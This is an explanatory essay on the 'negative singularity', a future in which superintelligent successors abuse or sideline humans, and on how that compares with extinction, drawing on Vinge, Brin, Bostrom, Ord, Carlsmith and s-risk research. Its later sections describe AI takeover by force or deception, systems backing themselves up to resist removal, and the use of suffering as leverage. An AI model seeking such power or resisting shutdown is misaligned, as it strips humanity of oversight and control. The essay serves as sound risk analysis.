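# The negative singularity: superintelligent successors that abuse or sideline humanity, and how this differs from extinction

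## What "negative singularity" means and where the term came from

A negative singularity is a future in which technology advances at a runaway pace and beings far more intelligent than humans gain the power humans now hold, with an outcome people living today would reject. Humans survive, but the new holders of power abuse them or leave them behind. The science-fiction writer and futurist David Brin included the term in a short list of possible fates for civilisation, alongside self-destruction, a positive singularity and a retreat into older ways of living.

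Negative singularities range from abuse to neglect. At one extreme, superintelligent machines might keep humans as labour or experimental subjects, or torment them on purpose, and many people would wish they were dead. At the other, the machines might bear humans no ill will. They would leave people the Earth, perhaps with food, medicine and peace, and pursue projects that no human could follow or influence. No one would be in pain, but no parliament, company or scientist would have a say in anything large. Almost everyone would call the torment a horror, but people disagree about whether the neglect would be one too, and that disagreement is central to much of the argument over the negative singularity.

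Humans have not gone extinct in either case, if extinction means the death of all human beings. Philosophers and futurists disagree about whether such a future would be better than extinction, worse, or about as bad.

### Singularity, superintelligence and the feedback argument

The word "singularity" was popularized in this sense mostly by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. In *Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) argued that technology would soon create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and he compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth. Five years later he reduced the idea to two claims: that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that once it exists, progress will be qualitatively harder to understand than any past advance. He borrowed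 the word from general relativity, where a singularity is a place where a smooth, simple model fails and physicists need a more complicated description. He thought the name's greatest weakness was that it suggested something becomes infinite, which he did not mean.

Superintelligence is a mind, or a system of minds, far better than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Superintelligent beings who come to hold the power humanity has now are humanity's successors. They need not be machines. In *Singularity visions* (2009), the host of a blog where Brin was a guest writer defined the singularity as the point at which an artificial intelligence "or a radically augmented human" surpasses ordinary people. A small class of enhanced humans dominating everyone else would therefore also count as a negative singularity.

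People usually expect the change to come fast because of an argument that the British mathematician I. J. Good published in 1965. If engineers build a machine that surpasses every human at every intellectual activity, it can design a better machine than its makers could, because designing machines is one of those activities. The better machine is also a better designer, so it can repeat the step. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that it would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control. Quotations often drop that condition. In Gizmodo's account, Good's argument is the first of three well-developed definitions of the singularity, although Good never used the word and thought of the invention as a benefit.

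If machines leave human intelligence far behind, in Good's sense, the resulting gap in ability doesn't by itself determine how humans fare. Parents of gifted children live with a small version of this gap and aren't harmed by it. A negative singularity also requires that the more capable party take over the decisions and then treat humans badly or ignore them. Good's condition that the machine be docile addresses this further requirement.

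Vinge considered several objections to the feedback argument. Max More, a transhumanist philosopher, had identified two assumptions behind it: that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically once machines reached human level, and that everything would then change within a few weeks at most. More found human-level machines fairly plausible but superintelligence much more remote. Vinge replied that most people he met already doubted that machines would reach human level, and he described a future in which they never do. In this future, the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. If E is the effectiveness of the best software, H is the power of the hardware and k is a constant, then E = k log H, and each doubling of H raises E by the same amount, k log 2. If hardware power doubles every two years, software therefore improves at a constant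 rate, and there is no intelligence explosion.

Vinge did not claim that this rule was true, and he admitted that he had offered no way to measure effectiveness. But he proposed a sign to watch for. He would bet on the straight line if engineers went on building deterministic software, and would expect the singularity if they began to get what they wanted from very powerful hardware by non-deterministic methods closer to biology. Developers of today's leading AI systems train large neural networks instead of writing out their behaviour by hand, which is much closer to the biological pattern. The sign helps predict whether superintelligence will come, but not what it would do with humans.

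### The exchange of 1998

In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson collected commentaries on Vinge's idea, including one by Brin. Brin listed three possible futures, which Vinge quoted in his reply. Civilisation might pass through a singularity or a lesser "phase shift" that left people more advanced and better informed, though perhaps with new troubles that nobody today can picture. It might destroy itself. Or it might retreat into a more traditional society that discourages the extravagant exploration that could lead to a singularity or a catastrophe.

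Vinge took these up in order. He found self-destruction quite plausible, since the calm of the 1990s might be a short pause before weapons of mass destruction became widely available. He added that if intelligence tends to lead to self-destruction, this would explain the Fermi paradox (the puzzle that so large a universe shows no trace of other civilisations) better than the singularity does. He thought a world in retreat would have ups and downs, including fallen civilisations. Most important for the later term, he called his own version of the singularity a limited notion that unfortunately "does not preclude side-effects such as the destruction of humanity".

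Brin and Vinge used the word "singularity" differently. Brin meant an achievement that made a society wiser, so a disaster that followed the arrival of superintelligence would have to count as self-destruction or fall outside his list. Vinge meant an event that could turn out well or terribly for the people who lived through it. If the word is used in Vinge's sense, Brin's list leaves out a future in which the technology succeeds and leaves humanity worse off.

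Brin had come close to describing that future in the same commentary. He asked whether, if artificial beings were destined to replace organic humans, people could design those successors to think of themselves as human, or whether people would simply become obsolete.

Vinge's replies to the other contributors describe some of the outcomes between triumph and destruction. Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist, had suggested that those who passed through a singularity would still have to deal with the rest of humanity for their physical needs. Vinge disagreed, writing that the new beings would probably soon have their own infrastructure and would not depend much on those who stayed behind. This matters because workers and taxpayers can bargain by withholding what others need from them. Once nobody needs anything from them, how well they live depends on what the stronger party chooses to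 allow.

The physicist Michael Nielsen had doubted that superhuman machines would dominate humans, by analogy with bacteria, which humans have never brought under control despite being far cleverer. Vinge liked the comparison. He thought humans and superhumans might share the same territory, and that humans might take the superhumans for another force of nature and not recognise them as intelligent. He also thought superintelligences might want to live elsewhere, such as on the surface of a neutron star, where higher data rates are possible. This would leave the Earth to its present inhabitants, though "second and third rate superhumans" might also stay behind. He cited a scenario by the roboticist Hans Moravec in which old-style humans get the Earth while there is hard competition everywhere else.

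Moravec's scenario is close to a pure case of humans left behind, but it would leave them vulnerable in the way bacteria are vulnerable to humans. Humans do not dominate bacteria, but they sterilise instruments and drain swamps with no thought for what lives there. That sort of coexistence protects no particular individual. Bacteria survive as a kind because they are numerous and adapt quickly, whereas humans are few and slow to breed by comparison.

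Vinge also imagined darker possibilities. In one, two states run rival military programmes, each convinced that the first to build a superintelligence will win for good. They spy on one another until the race comes down to a few final hours in which both take very big chances. He wrote that this might be a real extinction event. He also listed signs that a singularity was under way, including true, persistent unemployment caused by technology, as distinct from jobs moving to new sectors. In that case, he wrote, one would have to ask who, "or what", was receiving the economic return. He warned that his conjectures were not consistent with one another. They cover such a wide range of what could happen after superhuman intelligence arrives that a reader can infer almost nothing about the fate of humans from the word "singularity" alone.

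### From three futures to four

By the end of 2006, a longer essay by Brin was circulating under the title "Singularities and Nightmares: Extremes of Optimism and Pessimism About the Human Future". Willett (2006) recommended it that December in a short blog post, *What does the future hold?*, as an excellent summary of the possibilities. Brin described it on a page of his website, *DAVID BRIN's speculations about the future*, as one of the boldest and most popular essays on human destiny.

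The list now had four entries, which Brin's host gave in *Singularity visions* in this order: self-destruction, positive singularity, negative singularity and retreat. The host described retreat as neo-Luddism, after the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. Brin (2009) later repeated the list unchanged on the blog, in *Brin#2 Thoughts on the Singularity*, and referred readers to the essay for the detail.

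Brin told his host that friends who looked forward to the singularity thought he was an awful grouch, while conservative friends thought he was a "godmaker freak". The host recalled Brin's scepticism about the apotheosis foreseen by the French Jesuit Teilhard de Chardin, in which all minds merge into one. He also recalled Brin's speculations about artificial intelligences that pass through the singularity without caring about the humans who made them, which is the milder form of the negative singularity.

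Brin's division of the singularity into positive and negative kinds answers Vinge's 1998 complaint and can naturally be read as a reply to him, though this is an inference from the order of events and the fit between them. The fit is imperfect, because Vinge had pointed to the destruction of humanity, whereas people in a negative singularity survive but suffer or become irrelevant. Brin was also prompted by his own question about obsolescence, and may also have been prompted by *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a magazine essay in which the computer scientist Bill Joy argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species and that humanity should give up some lines of research.

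Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* divides the future differently, into four families of scenarios: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. Extinction overlaps with Brin's self-destruction, though an asteroid could also cause it. A plateau is something like Brin's retreat, but without the deliberate choice. The positive and negative singularity would both fall under posthumanity, because that label describes how far the leading beings have moved beyond the present human condition, regardless of who benefits. Brin classifies futures by how things go for people, so if two worlds had the same machines and physics, one could still count as a positive singularity and the other as a negative one.

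### A narrow sense and a wide one

Writers around the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) also used "negative singularity" more loosely, to mean any disastrous singularity, including one in which machines kill everybody. Some futurists were still using it that way in 2025.

People who picture the singularity as turning out either well or badly can easily use "negative singularity" in the wide sense, which includes extinction. In *Singularity visions*, Brin's host said the singularity could bring an era of wisdom, prosperity and happiness or could end the human species. A few lines later he gave Brin's list, which has separate entries for self-destruction and the negative singularity, without remarking on the difference. Vinge's usage also wavered. In 1998 he warned that a singularity could destroy humanity, but in his later talk *What If the Singularity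 Does NOT Happen* he called it the most likely non-catastrophic outcome and contrasted it with alternatives such as a return to nuclear brinkmanship.

Vague wording makes the trouble worse. Brin's essay *The future is not determined by AI's capabilities* (January 2026) describes "glowering doomers" who expect vast, cold and unsympathetic cyber-minds to crush humans. "Crush" may mean killing people or conquering them and ruling over them. "Defeat", "replace" and "the end of the human era", all common in writing on the subject, are ambiguous in the same way.

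Using one label for all these disasters made sense for an organisation that wanted to prevent every one of them. But the label doesn't help in comparing them, because we can't ask whether a negative singularity is worse than extinction if some negative singularities are extinctions. From here on, this report uses the term only in the narrow sense, for outcomes in which the successors have arrived, humans are still alive, and people of today would reject the result. If a superintelligence kills everyone, that counts as extinction. In Brin's scheme, that case fits best under self-destruction, since humans built the superintelligence.

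### Sorting the outcomes

Three questions are enough to tell the main outcomes apart.

| Outcome for humans | Are they alive? | Are they well? | Do they decide their own future? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinct | No | Nobody is left to be well or unwell | No |
| Abused | Yes | No | No |
| Sidelined | Yes | Yes, or at least not mistreated | No |
| Flourishing | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A negative singularity is an outcome in which superintelligent successors abuse or sideline humans. Abused humans are alive, but the successors make them suffer or use them against their own interests. Sidelined humans are alive and not mistreated, but they have no say in major decisions. Both groups are disempowered, which means a lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future. The term does not cover people who decide their own future and still live badly, as many societies have done without superintelligence.

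Disempowerment can happen in more than one way. In a takeover, AI systems gain control against humans' will, by force, deception or manoeuvre. In gradual disempowerment, machines replace humans step by step in the economy, culture and the state, without anyone launching an attack. The table records only where people end up, and either path could lead to any row but the last.

The term "existential catastrophe" overlaps with the categories in the table but doesn't match them exactly. It means an event that permanently destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had, with or without extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who popularized the idea, counted extinction as one of several kinds. Permanent abuse of all humanity would qualify on almost any view, but whether permanent sidelining qualifies depends on what someone values. People who think most of the value lies in humans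 governing themselves will call it a catastrophe, while those who think it lies in happy and interesting lives, whoever leads them, may not, provided that the humans are content or the successors' own lives go well.

An s-risk is a risk of suffering far greater than all the suffering so far. It differs from abuse of humans in scale and in who may suffer. A successor that tormented ten thousand captive humans and left the rest alone would be abusing people, but this would not be an s-risk, because history has exceeded that scale many times. An economy that ran on enormous numbers of suffering artificial minds might be an s-risk even if every human in it flourished.

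The rows are tidier than any real future would be, since successors might ignore most people and mistreat some. If a tenth of humanity were enhanced to superintelligence, they could sideline the other nine-tenths, and whether "humans" still decided anything would depend on whether the enhanced tenth counted as human. A sidelined population by definition cannot insist that its treatment continue, so it could drift into abuse or extinction whenever the successors' interests changed. Anyone who judges sidelining acceptable is therefore judging both the condition itself and the chance that it lasts.

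Calling one singularity positive and another negative in advance assumes that people can foresee something about a world run by greater minds, and Vinge's stronger statements about the singularity put that in doubt. If nothing can be known about what lies beyond it, nobody can tell beforehand which kind is coming or do anything to favour the better one. Several of the 1998 contributors objected to the claim that nothing can be known. Hanson held that a creature with a human level of understanding could grasp higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge conceded that he had no decisive argument against this. He still leaned intuitively towards strict unknowability, but he was prepared to defend only the milder claim that technology and progress in a superhuman world would be different in kind from the past, and less knowable.

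Vinge had also come to like the idea that superhumans might be less alien than people fear. Most of what happens in a human mind is unconscious, and the self-aware part may be quite small. A superhuman's mind could work the same way, with a conscious part no deeper than a person's but a vastly more capable unconscious, so that from outside it would look like someone with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge thought it was worth trying to imagine such beings whatever the odds of success, and wrote that doing so would be a matter of life and death if the transition turned out to be slow.

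Filling in the table takes only rough foresight. Someone who cannot follow a superintelligence's reasoning can still form a view on whether it would have a reason to kill people or keep them alive. The column about being well is the difficult one. Suppose the successors altered human wants, generation by generation, until everyone was content with a life that nobody today would choose. Those people would say they were well. This could still be a negative singularity by the definition at the start, because that definition uses the judgement of present-day humans as the test. A reader who doubts that present-day humans are the right judges therefore has a reason to doubt the word "negative" too.

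## The view that losing control is as bad as extinction

Some philosophers class a future in which humans are alive but permanently powerless with extinction, because humanity could have a very long future and either outcome would destroy nearly all of its value. They can hold this view without thinking that powerless people would suffer, or that dying is no worse for a person than losing power.

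### Parfit's comparison

The British philosopher Derek Parfit made the comparison behind this view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He described three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Almost anyone would rank them in that order, but Parfit thought the difference between the second and third was very much greater than the difference between the first and second. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago and the Earth should stay habitable for about another billion years, so history so far may be a tiny fraction of the whole. He expected most people to think the first difference was greater, since the 99% war already involves nearly all the killing.

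The lost future dominates the count, as a rough calculation shows. About 8 billion people are alive today, so the 99% war would kill 7.92 billion and leave 80 million. Suppose the survivors' descendants return to 8 billion and stay at that number for a million years, with each person living 80 years. That makes 12,500 successive populations of 8 billion, or 100 trillion lives. Killing the last 80 million people would prevent all of these lives, more than 12,000 for each person killed in the 99% war. The assumptions about the future are invented, but even 10,000 years would contain a trillion lives.

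Parfit thought extinction should also worry people who care less about the sum of happy lives than about science, art and progress towards a just society, because most of what humanity could achieve in these areas may still lie ahead.

If billions of deaths can be the smaller part of a catastrophe, a catastrophe of similar size might involve no deaths. Suppose machines take over, kill nobody and let humans live comfortably on Earth, but use the rest of the galaxy for something worthless. Humanity still loses whatever it would have made of the galaxy.

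The size of that loss depends on where the value of humanity's future would have come from. In the example above, people live all 100 trillion lives on Earth, and sidelined humans could still live every one of them. Sidelining is therefore nearly as bad as extinction only if most of what humanity could achieve lies beyond a comfortable life on one planet, or if such a life is worth little to people who don't govern themselves. If humanity would otherwise have settled a thousand worlds like Earth, keeping only one means losing 99.9% of the lives. For a reader who doubts that humans will ever settle other worlds, the case depends almost entirely on the value of self-government.

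### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Such a risk is a "terminal" risk to all of humankind. A terminal risk either kills its victims or cripples them irreversibly, leaving them far less chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. Bostrom's examples for a single person include death, permanent severe brain injury and a life sentence in prison. For a whole people, they are genocide and permanent enslavement.

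The prison example makes this grouping easy to accept, but many people would choose life in prison over execution. Two outcomes can both be terminal without being equally bad, so the definition alone doesn't show how bad powerlessness is compared with extinction.

Bostrom sorted existential disasters into four classes and took two of their names from the closing lines of T. S. Eliot's poem *The Hollow Men*.

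| Class | What happens | One of Bostrom's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster | A superintelligence told to solve a mathematical problem turns the solar system into a calculator |
| Crunch | Human life goes on, but humanity can never develop into posthumanity | A world government stops technical progress for good |
| Shriek | Some form of posthumanity arises, but it covers a very narrow part of what was possible and desirable | One enhanced mind takes over and shuts everyone else out |
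| Whimper | A posthuman civilisation arises, then gradually and irrevocably loses what people value | Evolutionary competition wears away humanity's core values |

Most negative singularities are shrieks. Bostrom's leading example is an upload, a mind copied from a human brain into a computer. If an upload improved itself fast enough while everybody else stayed at roughly human level, the world might come to reflect one egoist's preferences, and at worst it would be "worse than worthless". He also described a small group that controls the first superintelligence and imposes its own values on everyone. He lists a superintelligence with faulty goals twice, as a bang if it annihilates humankind and as a shriek if it takes over and carries out those goals. The same programming mistake could therefore lead to extinction or to a negative singularity.

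If humans lost their place gradually, with no takeover, the result would be more like what Bostrom called a "whimper". He thought such a process could take a long time but still call for early action, because it might be impossible to stop once it began.

Sidelined humans would also seem to fit the description of a crunch, since they survive but never become posthuman. But in Bostrom's crunches technology has stalled or collapsed, while in a negative singularity it has advanced rapidly without them. The classification is difficult because Bostrom used "posthumanity" for a society of highly enhanced beings "that we might one day be able to become", which doesn't describe machines that people build. He nonetheless listed flawed superintelligence among the shrieks, so he evidently meant that category to include machine successors too.

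### Later classifications

Bostrom reorganised the scheme in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) around technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation's productivity and control over nature are close to the highest possible. Humanity might go extinct before reaching maturity, or survive but stagnate permanently below it. It might reach maturity in a dismally and irremediably flawed way, which he called flawed realisation. Or it might reach maturity with good prospects and then ruin them.

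This removes the puzzle about posthumanity, because a negative singularity now counts as a flawed realisation whether the successors are uploads, enhanced humans or machines. It would instead count as ruination if machines served people well for centuries after maturity and then turned on them.

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He wrote that a takeover by AI need not kill everyone to be an existential catastrophe, since humanity would have permanently given up control of its future. Ord divided existential catastrophes into extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation remains intact but in a terrible form that it cannot escape. He distinguished dystopias that a small group enforces, those that nobody wants but that everyone's separate choices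 produce, and those that most people want. A takeover resembles the enforced kind, except that the enforcers are not people. Gradual replacement resembles the kind nobody wants. If the successors reshaped human wants until everyone was content, the result would be the kind most people want.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki described a similar scheme, with four possible results of a process involving AI: a disruption or catastrophe from which humanity can recover, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, permanent human disempowerment, and extinction. These results can overlap and need not occur in a fixed order. The scheme separately considers whether humans are biologically alive, whether civilisation keeps enough capacity for a viable future, and whether people have meaningful influence over its direction.

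A death toll cannot measure all three. Sienicki and Sienicki pointed out that a large and healthy population could remain permanently disempowered, while the survivors of an extremely deadly disaster might still be able to rebuild. Parfit's 99% war is an example of the second case if its survivors recover. If outcomes were ranked by deaths alone, that war would be almost as bad as extinction, and a bloodless takeover would not count as a disaster.

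Their distinction also affects estimates of risk. Let *c* be the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, *q* the chance that humanity avoids all three permanent outcomes if that catastrophe happens, and *g* the probability of reaching one of those outcomes without any such catastrophe. The total probability of a permanent outcome is then

*c*(1 − *q*) + *g*.

Suppose *c* is 10%, *q* is 80% and *g* is 3%. The catastrophe contributes 2 percentage points and the quiet route 3, so anyone who watches only for disasters misses more than half of the risk. Sienicki and Sienicki gave no estimates of their own. They acknowledged that calling disempowerment existential requires a judgement about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests count, so their scheme distinguishes the outcomes without showing that they are equally bad.

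### Carlsmith's premise

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made the equivalence an explicit step in an argument with six premises about events before 2070. The first five lead from the building of capable, planning AI systems to the permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans by such systems. The sixth is that this disempowerment, being unintentional, would be an existential catastrophe.

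Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true: 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. Their product is about 5%, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He said he hadn't thought very much about the sixth premise. At 95% it makes little difference, but a reader who put it at 50% and kept his other original figures would get about 2.7%. That reader would think a loss of control just as likely as Carlsmith did, and would disagree only about whether it amounted to a catastrophe.

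Carlsmith defined an existential catastrophe loosely, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths along which human civilisation could realistically develop. More precise definitions have problems. Ord had suggested, as one simple approach, that a catastrophe has happened when the best future still open to humanity is worth only a small fraction of the best one previously open to it. Carlsmith objected that after a takeover, excellent futures would still be "open" in the sense that the AI systems could bring them about if they wanted to, just as it is open to him to jump out of a window, so a takeover might not count as a catastrophe by that measure.

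Weighting each future by its probability deals with the window but creates another problem. If astronomers discovered that the universe was much smaller than they had believed, the expected value of humanity's future would fall, so the discovery itself would count as a catastrophe. Carlsmith left this problem unsolved and invited readers to substitute their own definition.

He stressed the word "unintentional". He thought humanity might one day be right to share power with AI systems, especially conscious and cooperative ones, and that such systems might have just claims to political rights. He did not argue that humans have a deep right to rule whatever they build. He wanted them to choose to share power knowingly, once they were wise enough to understand that choice, rather than have AI systems force it on them.

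Whether anyone intended the outcome doesn't change how much of the future it destroys, though. People could hand over power deliberately and end up in a terrible world, or lose it by accident and end up in a good one. The lack of a choice is mainly evidence about the size of the loss, because there is less reason to expect the successors' goals to produce anything people would value if nobody selected those goals with care.

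### Three conditions for equivalence

The argument depends on a valuable long future, a permanent loss of control, and a successors' world that is worth little. A simple formula shows how they work together. Let *N* be the value of the remaining lives of everyone now alive, and *F* the value of the long future under human control. Let *p* be the probability that a loss of control is permanent, and *k* the share of *F* that would still come about under the successors, including any good lives that sidelined humans lead. Extinction that leaves nothing behind costs *N* + *F*. If sidelining does no harm to people now alive, and a temporary loss of control costs nothing, the expected cost of sidelining as a fraction of the cost of extinction is

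*R* = *p*(1 − *k*)*F* / (*N* + *F*).

If *F* is 10,000 times *N*, the loss is certain to be permanent and the successors' world keeps 1% of the value, then *R* is about 0.99, and sidelining is almost as bad as extinction. If the chance of permanence falls to 10%, *R* falls to about 0.1. If the loss is certain to be permanent but the successors' world keeps half the value, *R* is about 0.5.

For someone who counts only people now alive, *F* and *R* are both zero. Extinction means 8 billion deaths, while sidelining harms living people only as much as they mind having no say. But abuse also harms people who exist, and it might even be worse for them than death.

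Parfit (2017) argued against principles that lead to this way of counting, including the principle that an act can't be wrong if it is worse for no one. Followed consistently, they imply that it would be neither bad nor wrong for everyone to choose to have no children and so end human history. He called the principles "deeply mistaken", given what later generations could achieve over the next million or billion years, on Earth and elsewhere in the galaxy. But someone who sees nothing wrong with an ending that everybody freely chose can keep the principles.

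Bostrom noticed that focusing on people alive today would greatly change his own classification. If a desirable posthuman world must include as many of them as possible, then a smooth transition eighty years from now counts as an existential disaster, because nearly all of them will have died first. By the same reasoning, successors who arrived soon and gave everyone a long and healthy life might be better than a human-run future that came too late. Bostrom left the question open.

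Discounting produces an intermediate position, in which the long future still counts but does not outweigh everything else. With a steady population and a discount of 1% a year, the whole future, however long, is worth only about 100 times as much as the present year. People now alive have decades left, so their lives make up a large part of that total.

Permanence also mattered in an older comparison between domination and mass death, the Cold War debate over whether it was better to be "red" or dead. The philosopher Jeff McMahan (1986) observed that no actual policy offered a plain choice between Soviet domination and nuclear war, though he thought comparing the two outcomes still had a place in one type of argument. A natural reason to prefer domination is that, unlike death, it can end. The Soviet Union dissolved five years after McMahan's essay. Bostrom used the same distinction when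 he classed a decade-long Nazi-style regime as endurable, however horrible, because humanity could eventually recover.

Machine rulers might not lose power the way human dictators do, by aging and dying, because software can copy itself. Carlsmith described a system with so many backups that people could remove it only by an extreme measure, such as shutting down the internet or destroying every computer. He added that once systems with long-term goals had gained power that humans could not take back, they would probably have reason to keep adding to it.

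These are reasons to expect a long period of control, but not necessarily a permanent one. Sienicki and Sienicki stressed that a failure to recover by some particular date doesn't prove permanence. Anyone who claims that the loss of control is permanent has to explain why every way of regaining it would keep failing, whereas extinction needs no such explanation. Even for someone who cares only about the long future, then, extinction is worse, because living people have some chance of regaining control. If that chance is one in a thousand, the difference hardly matters, but nobody has a good way to measure it.

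Carlsmith's doubts about his own premise concerned the worth of the successors' world. He conceded that losing control to AI systems would be far less bad if they made a good future. He rejected one reason for optimism, the idea that all sufficiently intelligent minds come to share the same goals because those goals are right. A program built to lose at chess, he argued, won't discover as it grows more intelligent that it ought to be trying to win. He gave more weight to the possibility that intelligent agents converge on cooperation because it benefits them, but he thought it unwise to rely on this once the machines were much stronger than humans. He also mentioned that the systems might be conscious and happy, might satisfy their own preferences, or might share some human values. How much the successors' own lives should count is disputed, and *k* can range from almost nothing to almost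 everything depending on the answer.

The value of the successors' world matters less when comparing extinction with disempowerment if the same machines would cause either one. The successors exist in both cases, so whatever they achieve counts equally in both. The outcomes differ only in the lives of the humans who are spared and their descendants. Someone who thinks the successors' future would be half as good as humanity's could therefore still consider the two outcomes almost equally bad, provided that the lost half is worth far more than anything people could enjoy on one planet. The same person would judge a virus that killed everyone and left no successors to be about twice as bad as either.

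## The view that abuse by successors would be worse than extinction

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asked how bad things could get for people if nobody could prevent the singularity or confine the machines. He wrote that the human race might go extinct, but that this "may not be the scariest possibility". He suggested what might be worse by pointing to the different ways people relate to animals.

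Those who think losing control is about as bad as extinction usually treat extinction as the worst possible outcome. They reason that losing control can at most destroy all of a good future. Vinge's remark suggests even worse outcomes, in which people, or minds like theirs, go on living in conditions worse than not existing.

### The analogy with animals

People keep some animals as companions, protect some in reserves, poison some as pests, farm others and ignore most of the rest. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) cited an estimate from the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations that people slaughtered 68 billion animals for food in 2012, or about 186 million a day and more than nine for every human then alive. The estimate comes from livestock statistics, so it excludes fish. It also doesn't show how the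 animals lived, but Sotala and Gloor added that factory farms mistreat large numbers of them to increase production.

Farmers and shoppers don't hurt animals out of malice. Baumann (2017), who writes on s-risks, observed that most people disapprove of animal suffering as such. They want tasty food, and the methods that produce it cheaply happen to hurt animals. Technical ability and indifference were enough to cause this suffering, so successors who had nothing against humans could still treat them terribly if human suffering came with something the successors wanted.

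The analogy is weakest on that last condition. Farms exist because animal products are useful, and a superintelligence would probably have no use for human meat, skin or muscle power. When tractors and lorries replaced working horses, people bred far fewer horses; they didn't start treating them worse on a larger scale. If humans became useless to their successors, their fate might be closer to the horse's decline, or to that of wild species that lose their habitat to a road, than to life on a factory farm.

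Vinge seems to have seen this. He wrote that some of the "crude physical abuses" were implausible, though a slightly different version of his essay omits the remark. His own, stranger example was a world of superhuman minds that still had plenty of jobs for minds of about human ability, such as running a device or handling the lower functions of a larger intelligence. Some of these minds might only process signals, and would be more like whales than people. Others might be very human, but with a single-minded dedication that would have put them in a mental hospital in the 1990s. Perhaps none of them would be flesh and blood, yet they might be the nearest thing to a human being left.

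Vinge also recalled I. J. Good's suggestion that we should treat our inferiors as we would like our superiors to treat us. He loved the idea, but reported that most of his friends didn't believe it. A superior being gains nothing obvious by following this rule, because its inferiors can't return the favour. Vinge thought that if humans could follow it anyway, this would be some evidence that such kindness is possible, though the figures for livestock are discouraging.

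### Labour, experiments and by-products

Vinge's scenario of minds used as components is an example of what *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) calls an incidental s-risk, in which an efficient way of reaching some goal causes vast suffering, though nobody is trying to cause it.

Competition could lead to forced labour. If uploads, or copied human minds, did most of the world's work and copying were cheap, employers could run millions of copies of whichever mind produced the most. Those might be contented minds, but Bostrom pointed out that anxious or unhappy ones might be more productive. Robin Hanson expects uploads to spend most of their time working and still be generally happy. Sotala and Gloor replied that this depends on economic pressure happening to favour well-being, and that Hanson gives no reason for hope if it doesn't.

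Minds could also suffer as test subjects. A superintelligence might simulate people to predict human behaviour, and more detailed simulations may predict better. At some level of detail, the simulated people might be conscious. The system could then put them through frightening or painful situations, record what they do, delete them and start again. Bostrom called this "mind crime". Living humans would be slower to test and require more resources, but the system might keep a few to check the simulations' accuracy.

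The third case is a workforce built from scratch. Animals evolved pain because it steers behaviour, and it may be a simple way to do that. A superintelligence that didn't care whether its worker robots or software assistants suffered might give them something like pain if that made them work better. They might feel nothing pleasant at all. Sotala and Gloor drew on a psychological theory in which fear and anger prompt specific responses, such as fleeing or attacking, while joy encourages open-ended play that builds skills and friendships. A central planner that supplied everything its workers needed would have little reason to make them playful, but it could still use the specific responses.

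All three cases depend on whether software can suffer, and on how complex it must be to do so. If very simple programs can suffer, an indifferent builder would create suffering without noticing. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-awareness, as some philosophers believe, it would be much rarer, and a good engineer could probably leave it out, since a system can correct its errors without feeling pain, as a thermostat does.

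In these cases the victims are mostly artificial. Machines could kill every human and then run trillions of suffering workers, and that future would be both an extinction and an s-risk. Human extinction would not prevent such suffering, so the suffering is a reason to fear callous successors whether or not they spare humanity. Humans are more likely to be the victims if the successors, or whoever directs them, have a particular reason to keep humans alive and hurt them.

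### Suffering as a threat

One such reason is leverage. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor described a conflict between two powerful parties, one compassionate and one callous. The callous party threatens to create suffering unless it gets its way. It would lose little by carrying out the threat, but the outcome would be very bad by the compassionate party's values.

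If the compassionate party gives in, no one suffers, but the callous party learns to make more threats. If the compassionate party refuses, the callous party must either back down or carry out the threat so that others will believe the next one. The callous party might also hurt some victims at the start to prove it is serious.

Even if humans were useless as workers, they could be valuable as hostages if some powerful agent cared about them, because an enemy could exploit that concern. Sotala and Gloor similarly warned that, in a world of several superintelligences, an AI with the backup goal of reducing suffering would give its rivals a reason to create suffering in order to control it.

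This route needs at least two powers that can't simply destroy each other, because a single superintelligence in full control would have nobody to threaten. It also needs a victim that sometimes gives in. Threatening the compassionate party would be pointless if it could prove that it would never do so. People find this hard to prove, and nobody knows whether superintelligent machines would do better.

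### Goals that are nearly right

An AI with goals wholly unlike human values would have no particular interest in people, while one with exactly the right goals would help them. An AI whose goals were almost right might care enough about people to keep them alive but get something else terribly wrong.

If the designers of a superintelligence gave it the goal of keeping as many people alive as possible, but forgot to include whether those people wanted to live, it would have a reason to prevent every death and no reason to relieve pain. It might hold billions of people in cramped wards, feed them through tubes and stop anyone who tried to die. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would have no reason to keep people alive in this way.

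Sotala and Gloor classed this danger as what Bostrom called flawed realisation. They noted that some methods for giving an AI human values would have it learn them from people, who have sometimes defended suffering for reasons that now look absurd. In Victorian London, for example, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might give women improper sexual dreams, which they thought worse than the pain. An AI that gave too much weight to such values, or to people's desire to punish, could build a world with much more suffering than an AI with no human values would.

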